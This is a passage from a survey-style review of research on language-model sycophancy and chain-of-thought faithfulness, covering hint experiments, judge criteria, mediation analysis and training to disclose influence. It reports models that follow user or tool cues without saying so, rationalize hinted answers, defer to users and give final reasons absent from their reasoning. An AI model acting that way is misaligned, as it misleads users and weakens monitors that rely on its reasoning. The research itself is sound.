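*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) disputes the conclusion that authority is unimportant. It argues that Wang and colleagues varied descriptions of competence instead of recognized roles, and that models may discount credentials people claim for themselves. Its own prompts attribute the opinion to someone other than the user, with roles ranging from first-year medical student to board-certified physician.

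The results are consistent if models respond to experts whom the user cites but not to users who call themselves experts. Shapira and colleagues found that an expert's opinion moved models much more than the user's own, while an unnamed acquaintance's moved them less. This pattern isn't obviously rational, because a user can invent a physician as easily as a medical degree, and the model has only the user's word for either.

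### Agreement and flattery

A response can flatter users without deferring to their opinions, though people often recognize sycophancy by its tone. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) built arithmetic and factual examples in which the truth of the user's claim and the presence of praise in the response varied independently. They averaged the model's internal values for each behavior and used the differences between averages as directions. The direction for praise had little in common with those for agreement at any layer (cosine similarity below 0.2). Adding the praise direction to the model's internal values made it praise users more but barely changed how often it agreed with them.

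*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work. A model could call a user's wrong guess brilliant and then correct it, or adopt the guess in a dry tone, so tone is a poor indicator of whether the model relied on the guess.

Vennemeyer and colleagues separated sycophantic agreement from what they call genuine agreement. In the middle layers, a score based on directions in the model's activations ranked the two kinds correctly more than 97 percent of the time. But they labeled agreement sycophantic when the user's claim was false and genuine when it was true, on questions the model could already answer. The score may therefore partly reflect whether the claim is true, and the model could still be agreeing with a true claim partly because the user made it.

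### Preferences that arrive by another route

An assistant may also learn what a user thinks from emails or saved notes. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the route affects disclosure. In one scenario, a county board is voting on resettling Afghan refugees, and the prompt reveals that the user is liberal or conservative. Other scenarios concern ethics, egalitarianism, trust in authority and level of expertise. The cue appears either in the user's message or in a software tool's output. It is either a plain summary of the preference or raw material from which the model must infer it. The test used 5,000 prompts with a cue and 100 without.

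The judge looked for more than a mention. The chain of thought had to state an intention to tailor the answer to the preference, which is close to an acknowledgement. Gema and colleagues then calculated

unrecorded adoption = (share of answers that follow the cue) × (1 − share of those whose text records the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue and 40 percent of those record it, unrecorded adoption is 30 percent.

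All 15 open models recorded the decision less often both when the cue came from a tool and when they had to infer it. They adopted cues without recording them 3 to 21 points more often when the cues came from tool output than from user messages. Instructing models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became worse at disclosing cues from user messages.

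The consistency across models is impressive, but the study doesn't establish how many of these answers relied on the cue. Depending on the condition, 43 to 58 percent of answers followed it. Each scenario appears with both preferences, so a model that always took the same side would match the cue half the time even if it ignored the cue. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping only cases where the model gave an uncommitted answer without the cue, but one uncommitted answer doesn't show what the model would do on another run. If cues in tool output caused fewer of the matching answers, there would have been less influence to disclose, and part of the gap would reflect weaker influence instead of poorer disclosure.

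The study also does not claim that models tailor their answers to users too much. A novice may need a simpler explanation than an expert, and tailoring an answer to that need is helpful.

### When the opinion changes the question

In the experiment by Seo and colleagues, the framing that lowered accuracy most was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was incorrect, accuracy fell by 29 points, compared with 16 for the next strongest framing, an expert's opinion. But a model that replies X has arguably answered the question correctly, since the user has just said what "we" think. Another framing also began with "We think" but asked what *you* think, and it can't have lowered accuracy by more than 16 points. Accuracy was therefore at least 13 points lower when the question asked what "we" think instead.

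A social setting can have a similar effect. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) first had its model act as a casual friend, then repeated the items with a neutral prompt and with one that asked for an expert's honest assessment. Agreement fell to 5 and 2 percent, respectively. The friendly role had apparently led the model to play along, so its agreement was weak evidence that the user's opinion had changed its assessment.

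The same difficulty affects a test that Guan and colleagues built from Scruples, a collection of real-life anecdotes with crowd verdicts on who was in the wrong. Their prompts either present the user as the anecdote's author or include the user's view of it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which reuses the test on 12 models, describes the suggestions as encouraging an incorrect moral judgment. But a judgment that differs from the crowd's is not necessarily incorrect, and a user's stated view could be a reasonable, if small, reason to reconsider.

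Authorship is a more revealing cue in one respect, because learning that the user wrote an anecdote provides little new evidence about who behaved badly. If the anecdote is the same, a more lenient verdict therefore seems to go beyond what the evidence supports. But knowing that the user wrote it also changes the task from judging a stranger to advising someone involved, so a gentler reply may be appropriate. Having the model choose from a fixed set of verdicts would help, because it could then word its reply tactfully without changing its judgment.

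### Courtesy, overcorrection and correct opinions

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) warns that politeness can resemble sycophancy. It can also resemble disclosure. A response that begins "Good point about carbon dioxide" refers to the user's opinion, and a lenient judge might count this as an acknowledgement even if the model says the same to everyone. One check is whether the phrase is equally common when the model rejects the opinion. If so, the phrase does not indicate whether the model relied on the opinion.

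A model may also overcorrect for a user's opinion. Suppose the user suggests B and the rate of B falls from 30 to 15 percent. The opinion affected the answers, but an experiment that counts only switches toward B would discard most of the evidence. Botas and colleagues' scale would give this model a negative slope. Their overall score averages slopes across propositions, so deference on some topics and overcorrection on others could produce a score near zero.

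Reliance on a user's opinion is hardest to detect when the opinion is correct, because the model may have given the same answer without it. Running the same question with an incorrect opinion can help. Seo and colleagues tested both kinds, and all 14 models were most accurate with a correct opinion and least accurate with an incorrect one. A model that answers A when the user says A, and B when the user says B, is responding to the user, whatever it would have answered alone. This doesn't prove that it used the correct opinion, because it might consider the user's opinion only after noticing a disagreement.

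## Deciding whether the chain of thought disclosed the cue

Researchers disagree about what counts as disclosing a hint, and the judges that apply their criteria make many mistakes. These problems complicate a question that should be easier to answer than whether the hint mattered, because anyone can read the text.

### Three criteria

The loosest criterion is any mention of the cue, which even a keyword search can detect. A stricter one is acknowledgement. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), for example, instructs its judge to count a user's guess as disclosed only if the solution uses it to justify the final answer.

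The third criterion is that at least one written step depends on the cue. Bürger and colleagues tell their judge to label a fact about a patient as influential if any sentence uses it to support, weigh against or rule out a diagnosis. This is close to acknowledgement but broader, because the diagnosis doesn't have to be the model's final one. Negative facts count too, such as when the model writes that a diagnosis is unlikely because the patient has had no thyroid surgery.

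The three criteria can give different labels to the same text. Here is an invented answer to the greenhouse question:

> The professor indicates B. If that is right, the question must be about which gas controls the greenhouse effect, not which one absorbs the most heat. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and sets the temperature, which determines how much water vapor the air holds. Carbon dioxide therefore controls the effect, so the answer is B.

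| Criterion | Disclosed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any mention | Yes | The text refers to the professor |
| Reason for the answer | No | The stated reason for B is that carbon dioxide controls the effect |
| Dependent step | Yes | The model reinterprets the question to fit the professor's answer |

A generous judge might count the reinterpretation as part of the justification and change the "no" to a "yes". The labels would also change if the second sentence began "The question must be asking", because the text would still mention the professor but no written step would depend on the hint.

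Some judges apply a stricter test. In the 30-model replication of Chen and colleagues' experiment, the judge had to decide whether the written argument would probably have failed to reach the answer without the hint. Zaman and Srivastava require the text to make it easy to see that the cue caused the choice. Their judge answers "no" if the model mentions the professor but adds that it would have picked the same option anyway, so a model that falsely denies relying on the cue gets the same label as one that never mentions the cue.

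### The same texts with different classifiers

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the 10,276 switches from the 12-model hint experiment. A search for 38 keyword patterns put disclosure at 74.4 percent. Running the same search, then passing the texts without a match to a panel of three language models, put it at 82.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, put it at 69.7 percent. The 74.4 percent figure is doubtful because the paper's keyword rates for each type of hint average about 82 percent.

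Much larger differences appear within some types of hint. The table includes Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which two classifiers agree, and p_e is the share expected if their labels were unrelated.

| Hint | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
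| Model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Unauthorized access | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

When the cue was the professor's opinion, the keyword-and-panel classifier and Sonnet agreed on 56.5 percent of texts, compared with about 54 percent expected by chance. In 883 cases only the keywords and panel reported disclosure, and in 2 cases only Sonnet did. A typical text on which they disagreed mentions the professor's suggestion, works through the chemistry and reports arriving at the same answer. A keyword search counts this as disclosure, but Sonnet treats the mention of the professor as incidental.

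The choice of classifier also changes which models appear most open. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of 12 with the keywords and panel but seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third.

Young attributes the gap to different definitions of disclosure (mention versus dependence) rather than measurement error. This is convincing for the professor's opinion, but less so for metadata, where each classifier found disclosures that the other didn't. In one example, Sonnet classifies the phrase "expected format" as an implicit reference to metadata, which looks like overreading. The panel also received only the first 4,000 characters of each chain of thought, so it could have missed later disclosures. Without human labels, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to error.

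Two judges with the same instructions can also disagree, as Claude 3 Opus and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 did about DeepSeek-R1's texts in the 30-model replication. In one case, R1 reasoned that a competent patient may refuse insulin, then chose to seek a court-appointed guardian, the option that the leaked grading code favored. Only the newer judge counted the text as disclosing the code. An earlier version of the instructions told judges to lean toward "not disclosed" when unsure, but that guidance usually changed the rates by less than 1 percent, and by about 4 percent for Claude 3 Opus.

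### How a judge can be 80 percent accurate and miss most disclosures

Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge, gpt-oss-20b, against their own labels for 100 switches. The two agreed on 80 percent. Yet only 36 percent of the texts that the judge flagged as disclosures really were disclosures (its *precision*), and it found only 31 percent of the disclosures that the researchers had found (its *recall*). Their percentages imply these counts:

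| | Researchers: disclosed | Researchers: not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: disclosed | 5 | 9 |
| Judge: not disclosed | 11 | 75 |

Of the 80 texts on which they agreed, 75 contained no disclosure. Most texts in the sample contained none, so a judge that always answered "no" would have been right 84 percent of the time.

The judge's overall disclosure rate was nevertheless close to the researchers' rate (14 percent compared with 16), because its false alarms almost balanced its misses. GPT-4o, which they tested on the same texts, was more accurate (87 percent) and more precise (80 percent), but it flagged only about 5 of the 100 texts, so its disclosure rate was further from the researchers' rate. Since a judge can be more accurate on individual texts and still give a less accurate overall rate, a study needs to check whichever kind of accuracy it depends on.

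If F is the true disclosure rate, a judge reports on average

recall × F + false-positive rate × (1 − F)

For gpt-oss-20b, recall is 5/16 and the false-positive rate is 9/84. The judge would therefore flag about 11 percent of texts as disclosing the hint if none did, and only 31 percent if all did. A reported rate of 20 percent would correspond to a true rate of about 45 percent. This correction is uncertain because the sample contains only 16 disclosures, so the recall could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 56 percent.

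The hand-labeled sample still supports Zaman and Srivastava's finding that the models they tested seldom disclosed hints. They also repeated their other faithfulness tests on only the texts that contained no words from the hint, where missed disclosures are much less likely, and reached the same conclusions.

Some judges do better. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), three people labeled 500 explanations, and the judge matched the majority label on 93.6 percent of them. Most disagreements were over weak, indirect references to the hint, such as a model saying it had some concerns about including an item. Like the 80 percent above, this figure is hard to interpret without separate error rates for disclosures and omissions.

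### Which text the judge reads

A judge may receive the raw chain of thought, a summary of it or only the final answer, and the label can depend on which, since a summary may leave out a mention of the cue. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), in May 2026 Anthropic's developer interface could return the reasoning in full, as a model-written summary or not at all, with the default depending on the model. OpenAI's interface returned only summaries.

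*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the reasoning and final answers of the same 12 open models in 10,506 cases where a model gave the incorrect answer that the hint suggested. A keyword search classified the reasoning and the final answer separately.

| Where hint-related words appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
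| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who reads only the final answers would miss most mentions of the cue. The share of cases in which the model mentioned the cue only in its reasoning ranged from 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash.

The models concealed less than these figures suggest. The keywords include ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "pattern", which can easily occur by chance in thousands of tokens of reasoning. Many final answers were a single letter, which can't disclose anything but doesn't give a false reason either. About 6.5 percent of the outputs also reached a length limit, which may have cut off part of the answer.

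A few cases are more troubling than omission because the final answer gives a reason that is absent from the written reasoning. On a question about diabetic patients and urinary catheters, R1's reasoning included evidence for option B, but the hint favored D. The final answer was D, with a supporting argument about dilute urine that appeared nowhere in the reasoning.

Training a model to disclose influences in its reasoning may not affect what it discloses in its final answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested a model trained this way and measured how well its acknowledgements distinguished suggestions that had influenced it from those that had not. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups, was 0.74 for the reasoning but 0.50, or chance level, for the final answer.

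### The chance that one of several texts discloses the hint

For their resampling test, Zaman and Srivastava adapted a formula from research on code generation, where it gives the chance that at least one of k programs works. For each question, let n be the number of sampled responses that switched to the hinted answer, and c the number of those that disclose the hint. Then

faithful@k = average over questions of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

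where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that a random selection of k responses contains no disclosure. If 2 of 10 responses disclose the hint, faithful@1 is 0.20 and faithful@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

The score rose most with the professor's hint in two larger models, as it did in the small ones. Llama-3.3-70B's score passed 0.8 with that hint at k = 32 but rose little with metadata or black squares. Qwen-3-32B's score rose with all three hints, though less with metadata and black squares. The results exclude questions with fewer than 32 switched responses, so they cover only questions where the hint worked often.

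An obvious objection is that faithful@k picks out lucky runs. The hint may have shaped every response, with only some of them saying so, or the model may describe its reasoning accurately only on occasion. Zaman and Srivastava concede that the measure can't distinguish these possibilities for a single question, but offer three arguments against luck as the main explanation:

- The score rises steadily with k.
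- The curves have different shapes for different hints, whereas random disclosure should produce similar growth.
- Texts that don't mention the hint still carry part of its effect on the answer.

The steady rise is no evidence either way, because the formula guarantees that the score can't fall as k grows. The different shapes don't rule out luck either. Random disclosure at a rate of 10 percent for the professor's hint and 0.5 percent for metadata would give scores of about 0.81 and 0.08 at k = 16, so one curve would look steep and the other flat. The last argument is stronger, but it comes from the separate mediation experiments. Faithful@k does show that a model *can* disclose a particular hint, which is useful to know before training it to do so more often.

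### Scoring a text by what it helps a reader predict

Another approach, which doesn't require a definition of disclosure, is to give a reader the text and check whether they can predict the model's answer to a changed prompt. For the greenhouse question, the changed prompt could omit the professor's sentence. If the text includes "I would have chosen A, but the professor says B", the reader can make the right prediction. The invented passage above might also allow the right prediction, because a reader can see that its interpretation of the question came from the professor.

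Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this idea to 18 models, using seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. A model answered a yes-or-no or two-option question and explained its answer. Five other models, the predictors, then guessed its answer to a similar case from the same dataset, usually one that differed in at most two features. Each predictor guessed once without the explanation and once with it, over 7,000 pairs of questions in all. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

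NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen3-32B, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 71.2 to 81.4 percent, a normalized simulatability gain (NSG) of about 36 percent. Across the 18 models, NSG ranged from 11 to 37 percent, so every model's explanations helped on average. But for 5 to 15 percent of explanations, all five predictors were wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, the model swerved. Its explanation omitted the influence of gender and led readers to the wrong prediction.

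An explanation can help a predictor without revealing much about the model that wrote it. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The score fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family, so the replacements provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. They take the small advantage of a model's own explanations as a sign of self-knowledge. The rest of the benefit may come largely from correcting the predictors, which too often guessed that a model would change its answer. Explanations roughly halved that error. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 points of accuracy from explanations, compared with 11 to 12 for the others.

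The main results also concern explanations written for users. With the Qwen3 models' raw chains of thought, the scores were positive but lower. The chains of thought were about five times as long as the explanations, which may have made the relevant factors harder to find.

### Training on predictions

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train a model using predictions of its answers. The model answers a two-option question with a cue in the prompt, and a second model reads the chain of thought and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, a copy of the original model rewrites the chain of thought to state the cue's influence more accurately. Training then makes chains of thought that allow correct predictions more likely and misleading ones less likely. It does not penalize the model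 for following the cue.

The main measure, G-mean, is the square root of recall times specificity. Recall is the share of cue-influenced answers that the predictor identifies, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it leaves unflagged. For gpt-oss-120b, training raised G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On a set of logical inference problems, recall rose from 12 to 87 percent while false alarms stayed below 3 percent. In a separate test on Qwen3-235B, describing the procedure in the prompt helped by about 11 points, while training helped by about 36.

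After training, gpt-oss-120b sometimes wrote that it was deferring to the user. When asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut, it argued that this was wrong, then wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective". Such a statement makes it easy to predict how the model would have answered without the user's opinion.

The method worked much less well for general changes to the question, such as asking about a different entity, than for cues. Accuracy improved by about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the improvement came from more predictable answers, not more informative texts. The method also helped less with cues against an option. For Qwen3-235B, G-mean rose from 34 to 72 percent with cues in favor of an option, but only from 53 to 57 percent with cues against one, such as a fake code comment marking it as incorrect.

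Another experiment suggests why general changes are hard to cover in an explanation. The researchers moved the cue from the original prompt to the changed one, so the model had to explain in advance how it would respond to a cue it hadn't received. It learned to discuss possible cues but had to guess which one would appear. An explanation can't describe the model's response to every possible change, so its score depends on which changes the researchers choose.

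### What prediction misses

Randomness in the answers limits the score even for a perfectly accurate text. Without the hint, the model in the greenhouse example answers A in 40 percent of runs, more often than any other option, so the best guess about a single run would be right only 40 percent of the time. Asking the reader to predict the rates instead of one answer would avoid this. Mayne and colleagues estimated that inconsistent answers capped the score at 78 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91 percent for Gemma 3 27B. Both models scored about 35 percent, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

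Mistaking chance for a cue's influence is a more serious problem in training. Hase and Potts compare one answer with the cue to one answer without it, so some of the changes they attribute to cues could be due to chance. Training on those cases would reward the model for claiming an influence that wasn't there. The reward can also lead the model to follow cues more often, because it gives extra weight to texts that reveal an influence the predictor would otherwise miss. Hase and Potts chose the weight to keep the rate of influence roughly constant.

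Testing whether a reader can predict the model's answer without the hint also misses cases where the model copied the hint but would have given the same answer anyway. A reader who predicts no change is right, so a chain of thought that omits the copying gets full marks. Changing the hint to a different answer could expose the omission, because a reader of the original chain of thought would have no reason to expect the model to switch.

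## Causal mediation through the chain of thought

As the greenhouse example showed, a cue can change which argument the model writes, or it can change the answer the model gives after writing an argument. In a causal graph, the first effect follows a path from the cue through the chain of thought to the answer, and the second follows an arrow directly from the cue to the answer. *Causal mediation analysis* measures how much of the cue's effect follows each path.

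The split is relevant to the common suspicion that when a model doesn't mention a hint, it chose the hinted answer immediately and wrote an argument for it afterwards. That argument would be a rationalization, and the answer would not depend on it.

### Four combinations of prompt and text

An experimenter can separate the paths by pairing each prompt with a text the model wrote for the other prompt. Let p(x, z) be the probability of the target answer, where x = 1 if the prompt contains the hint and z = 1 if the model wrote the text for the prompt with the hint. Here are some invented values.

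| | Text written without the hint | Text written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.35 | 0.80 |

The values 0.10 and 0.80 come from ordinary runs, so they are p0 and p1. The other two come from splices. Judea Pearl's definitions of 2001 then give:

- Natural direct effect: p(1, 0) − p(0, 0) = 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25
- Natural indirect effect: p(0, 1) − p(0, 0) = 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35
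- Total effect: p(1, 1) − p(0, 0) = 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70

The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.60, which leaves 0.10 for *interaction*, the extra effect of having the hint and the hinted text together. For example, a hinted text might end without choosing between water vapor and carbon dioxide, and the professor's sentence could then decide the answer.

Because of the interaction, there is no single correct way to divide the hint's effect. Swapping the hinted text into the run without the hint accounts for 0.35 of the 0.70, or half. Swapping it out of the run with the hint lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.35, so the text accounts for 0.45, or 64 percent. If a study reports only one of these figures, readers should know which run was chosen as the starting point.

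Researchers who study people can't give one person another person's thoughts, so they have to rely on assumptions to estimate what would happen if they could. With a language model, researchers can paste a chain of thought written without the hint into a prompt that contains it, or the reverse, and read off the probability of each answer. They can also keep one chain of thought fixed and measure how much the answer still depends on the hint. This doesn't show whether a single answer relied on the hint, because nobody can tell whether the model would have written the same chain of thought without it.

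### What the spliced texts carry

Zaman and Srivastava ran this analysis on cases where the model switched to the hinted answer and its text contained no word from the hint. One question was whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the model wrote that the mercury would resist the coin's movement and answered no. With a hint that a professor favored yes, it wrote that flowing mercury would pull the coin along. Another question was what kind of electrical path a computer needs. The correct answer is "closed", but with metadata pointing to "open", the model wrote that the path must be unobstructed and therefore open.

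With the professor's hint, the indirect effect differed from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, two of school science questions (OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy) and one of yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA). It was often about as large as the direct effect, but the direct effect was larger for Gemma 3 4B on both science sets, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama 3 8B on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA. The balance varied more consistently with the type of hint. Metadata, which contains the answer, acted mostly directly, while black squares acted mostly through the text.

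The results for larger models were less uniform. Llama 3.3 70B showed an indirect effect for every type of hint. Qwen-3-32B showed one for the professor's hint on StrategyQA, but with metadata its indirect effect was negative on both datasets tested. When the texts it wrote with the metadata were moved to a prompt without it, they made the hinted answer less likely, even though the model had given that answer when it wrote them. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the written reasoning may play a suppressive role in such models. The reasoning may have supported the answer the model would have given without the hint, and the model then gave the one in the metadata. The effect can't have been very large, because the text written without the metadata had led to a different answer, so the hinted answer's probability was at most 50 percent to begin with.

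They also report that hinted texts work partly by making the other options less likely. This is hardly a separate finding. If nearly all the probability goes to the listed options, the others must lose whatever one option gains, and any difference between the two sets of results comes from probability on tokens that aren't options.

Do these results refute the suspicion of rationalization? Zaman and Srivastava take a non-zero indirect effect as evidence that the texts are not purely post hoc. But a good rationalization would have an indirect effect too. Imagine a model that follows the hint whatever it has written, and then writes persuasive arguments for the hinted answer:

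| | Text written without the hint | Text written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The natural indirect effect is 0.60, because the argument would shift the model's answer even without the hint. But when the hint is present, the text makes no difference. The direct effect is 0.70, and the interaction is −0.60. A study can detect this pattern only if it reports all four probabilities, or at least the change from swapping the text while the hint stays in the prompt.

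The analysis includes only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. If an irrelevant edit led the model to a different argument that happened to end at the same answer, pasting that argument into the original prompt would also make the model give that answer. Running the same analysis on switches caused by neutral edits would show how much of the indirect effect is specific to hints. It would also help to remove any closing line that states the answer, as several of the printed examples have, because pasting such a line into another prompt effectively tells the model what to answer.

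### Taking the text away

Earlier experiments tested only whether the answer depends on the chain of thought at all. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased them and replaced them with filler. To compare models of different sizes, they used a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. They read a high share as a sign of post hoc reasoning. In a family of models ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, the 13-billion-parameter model had the lowest share.

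Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found a confound in this measure. A weak model may repeat its answer only because it prefers a certain letter. To correct for this, they asked each question twice without a chain of thought, shuffling the options in between, and counted how often the model chose the same letter both times. They then calculated

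normalized score = (share of answers unchanged by the chain of thought) / (share of letters unchanged by shuffling)

A model that always answers A scores 1/1 = 1. A model that knows every answer to a set of four-option questions also never changes its answer, but it picks the same letter only about a quarter of the time after the options are shuffled, so it scores 1/0.25 = 4. With this correction, the smallest models in the open Pythia family no longer stood out as unfaithful, and the V-shaped curve mostly flattened.

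The normalized score correlated closely with accuracy (R² = 0.74, compared with 0.025 before the correction), and Bentham and colleagues doubt that it is very informative about faithfulness. As the example shows, some of this correlation is built in, because an accurate model follows the content of the options when they change position, which lowers the denominator. Their objection to the original measure still holds, since an answer that stays the same without the chain of thought may reflect knowledge, a preference for one letter or a hint.

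Zaman and Srivastava used a filler test on texts that did not disclose the hint. They replaced each text with three dots and left the hint in the prompt. If the answer changed, they counted the text as contributing. The table combines their counts for OpenbookQA and StrategyQA. It omits Llama 3 8B, which often produced empty texts after a hint.

| Model | Professor | Metadata | Black squares |
|---|---|---|---|
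| Gemma 3 4B | 11% | 6% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23% | 38% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | Under 1% | 37% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 27% | 12% | 61% |

For most of the models, this fits the mediation results, with the answer depending on the text least for metadata and most for black squares. But if the answer stays the same when dots replace the text, that doesn't show the text had no effect, because the hint and the text may each have been enough to produce it. If the answer changes, the model needed some reasoning, but the hint may not have worked through that reasoning. Repeating the test without the hint would at least show how often the dots alone produce the target answer.

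The same paper applied a test by Martin Tutek and colleagues that alters the model instead of the text. The experimenter trains the model to assign a lower probability to one written step, then asks for the answer without any chain of thought. If "unlearning" any single step changes the answer, the whole text counts as faithful. Among the texts that could be tested, 57 to 97 percent met this criterion for Llama 3.2 3B, depending on the dataset and hint, but only 0 to 55 percent did for Gemma.

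These percentages depend heavily on how strongly the experimenter trains the model. In trial runs with Gemma on ARC-Easy, doubling the learning rate raised the share of faithful texts from 27 to 80 percent, and a tenfold increase raised it to 100. Stronger training also damages the model. At the doubled rate, 11 percent of its answers to unrelated questions changed, up from about 4. Zaman and Srivastava therefore chose settings that left at least 95 percent of those answers unchanged in trials. But a text counts as faithful if even one round of unlearning changes the answer, so the chance of a false positive grows with the number of steps. If each round had a 5 percent chance of changing the answer by accident, a text with five steps would be wrongly counted as faithful about 23 percent of the time.

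### Watching the answer form

Cutting off the chain of thought at many points shows when the model arrives at its answer. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) left the cue in the prompt, stopped the model after each step and recorded the probability of the answer it would eventually give. A flat probability curve means the model was as confident in that answer before it wrote anything as it was at the end.

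Models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output depended most on their chain of thought. Across all the datasets, without regard to cues, their final answer differed from their initial one 65 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for ordinary chat models and for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. The same contrast appeared when a cue had changed the answer. In two of the smaller R1-trained models, confidence in the cued answer often rose during a chain of thought that never acknowledged the cue. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, confidence was high from the start and stayed high, even when the chain of thought did acknowledge the cue. Whether a chain of thought acknowledges the cue is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it guided the answer.

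In the R1-trained models, the sharpest rise often came at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues think this means the model needed the entire text. It could also mean that the last step states the conclusion.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested how a model continues reasoning it wrote with a hint once the hint is removed. They gave exam questions to a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, with a hint that a professor favored a wrong option. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate at which the model chose that option by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They pasted its first sentence into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times, then repeated this with the first two sentences, and so on to the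 end.

The more of the text Macar and colleagues pasted in, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually climbed gradually instead of jumping at one sentence, and the model did not immediately reject the borrowed reasoning as flawed. They call this "nudged reasoning". They argue that writing a chain of thought involves many small decisions about which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to reconsider, and that the hint biases these decisions a little at a time. In the texts they collected, the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30 percent less often when the model had received a hint.

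Small biases can add up to a large effect. As a crude illustration, suppose a text contains 25 decisions that each favor A or B, and the majority determines the answer. If every decision is a coin toss, B wins half the time. If the hint raises B's chance at each decision to 55 percent, B wins 69 percent of the time. No individual decision would look suspicious, and most would have gone the same way without the hint.

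The rising curves are weaker evidence for this account than the missing "Waits". Macar and colleagues selected texts that end in the hinted answer, and in any such text the probability of that answer must rise from the model's base rate to near certainty. Gradual climbs also occur without hints. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) found one in 59 percent of the wrong answers that a small Qwen model reached on math problems with no hint. The professor's hint may not even have influenced some of the 40 texts. If a hint raises a rate from 30 to 41 percent, the excess fraction is only about a quarter. The most helpful comparison would be with texts that reached the same wrong answer without a hint.

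Du and colleagues also tested a cue suggesting that the author of an anecdote was not in the wrong, using 100 anecdotes from Scruples in which the crowd clearly blamed the author. They defined the value of a partial text as the probability that the model would reach the original final answer if it continued from there, and estimated it from 50 continuations at each step. They counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95 percent confident that it had changed this value by more than 0.1. The share of responses containing a consequential step was 58 percent without the cue and 15 percent with it.

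Most of the drop follows from the definition. With the cue in the prompt, the model agreed with it 95 percent of the time, so a typical response began with a value of about 0.95, and no step could raise that by more than 0.1. Du and colleagues point out that a step can be logically necessary and still not count as consequential if the model would reliably write something equivalent. The 15 percent figure therefore shows that the outcome was predictable once the cue was in the prompt, not that the reasoning was unnecessary.

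This also explains how their result can be compatible with nudged reasoning. When the hint is in the prompt, the hinted answer is already likely, so a text that leads to it adds little to its probability. The same text might raise that probability substantially if the hint were removed.

### Planting a reason

If a model's answer depends on its chain of thought, inserting a reason there should change the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* tested this with 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, which was Einstein in this example. The experimenters started the model's reasoning with a sentence telling it to leave that item out, and gave either a plausible reason (pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name) or an extreme one (hatred of humans). When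 they asked the model why the item was missing, a judge checked whether the reply credited the planted reason.

| Model | Item included, plausible reason | Item included, extreme reason | Reason disclosed, plausible | Reason disclosed, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 26% | 35% | 5% |
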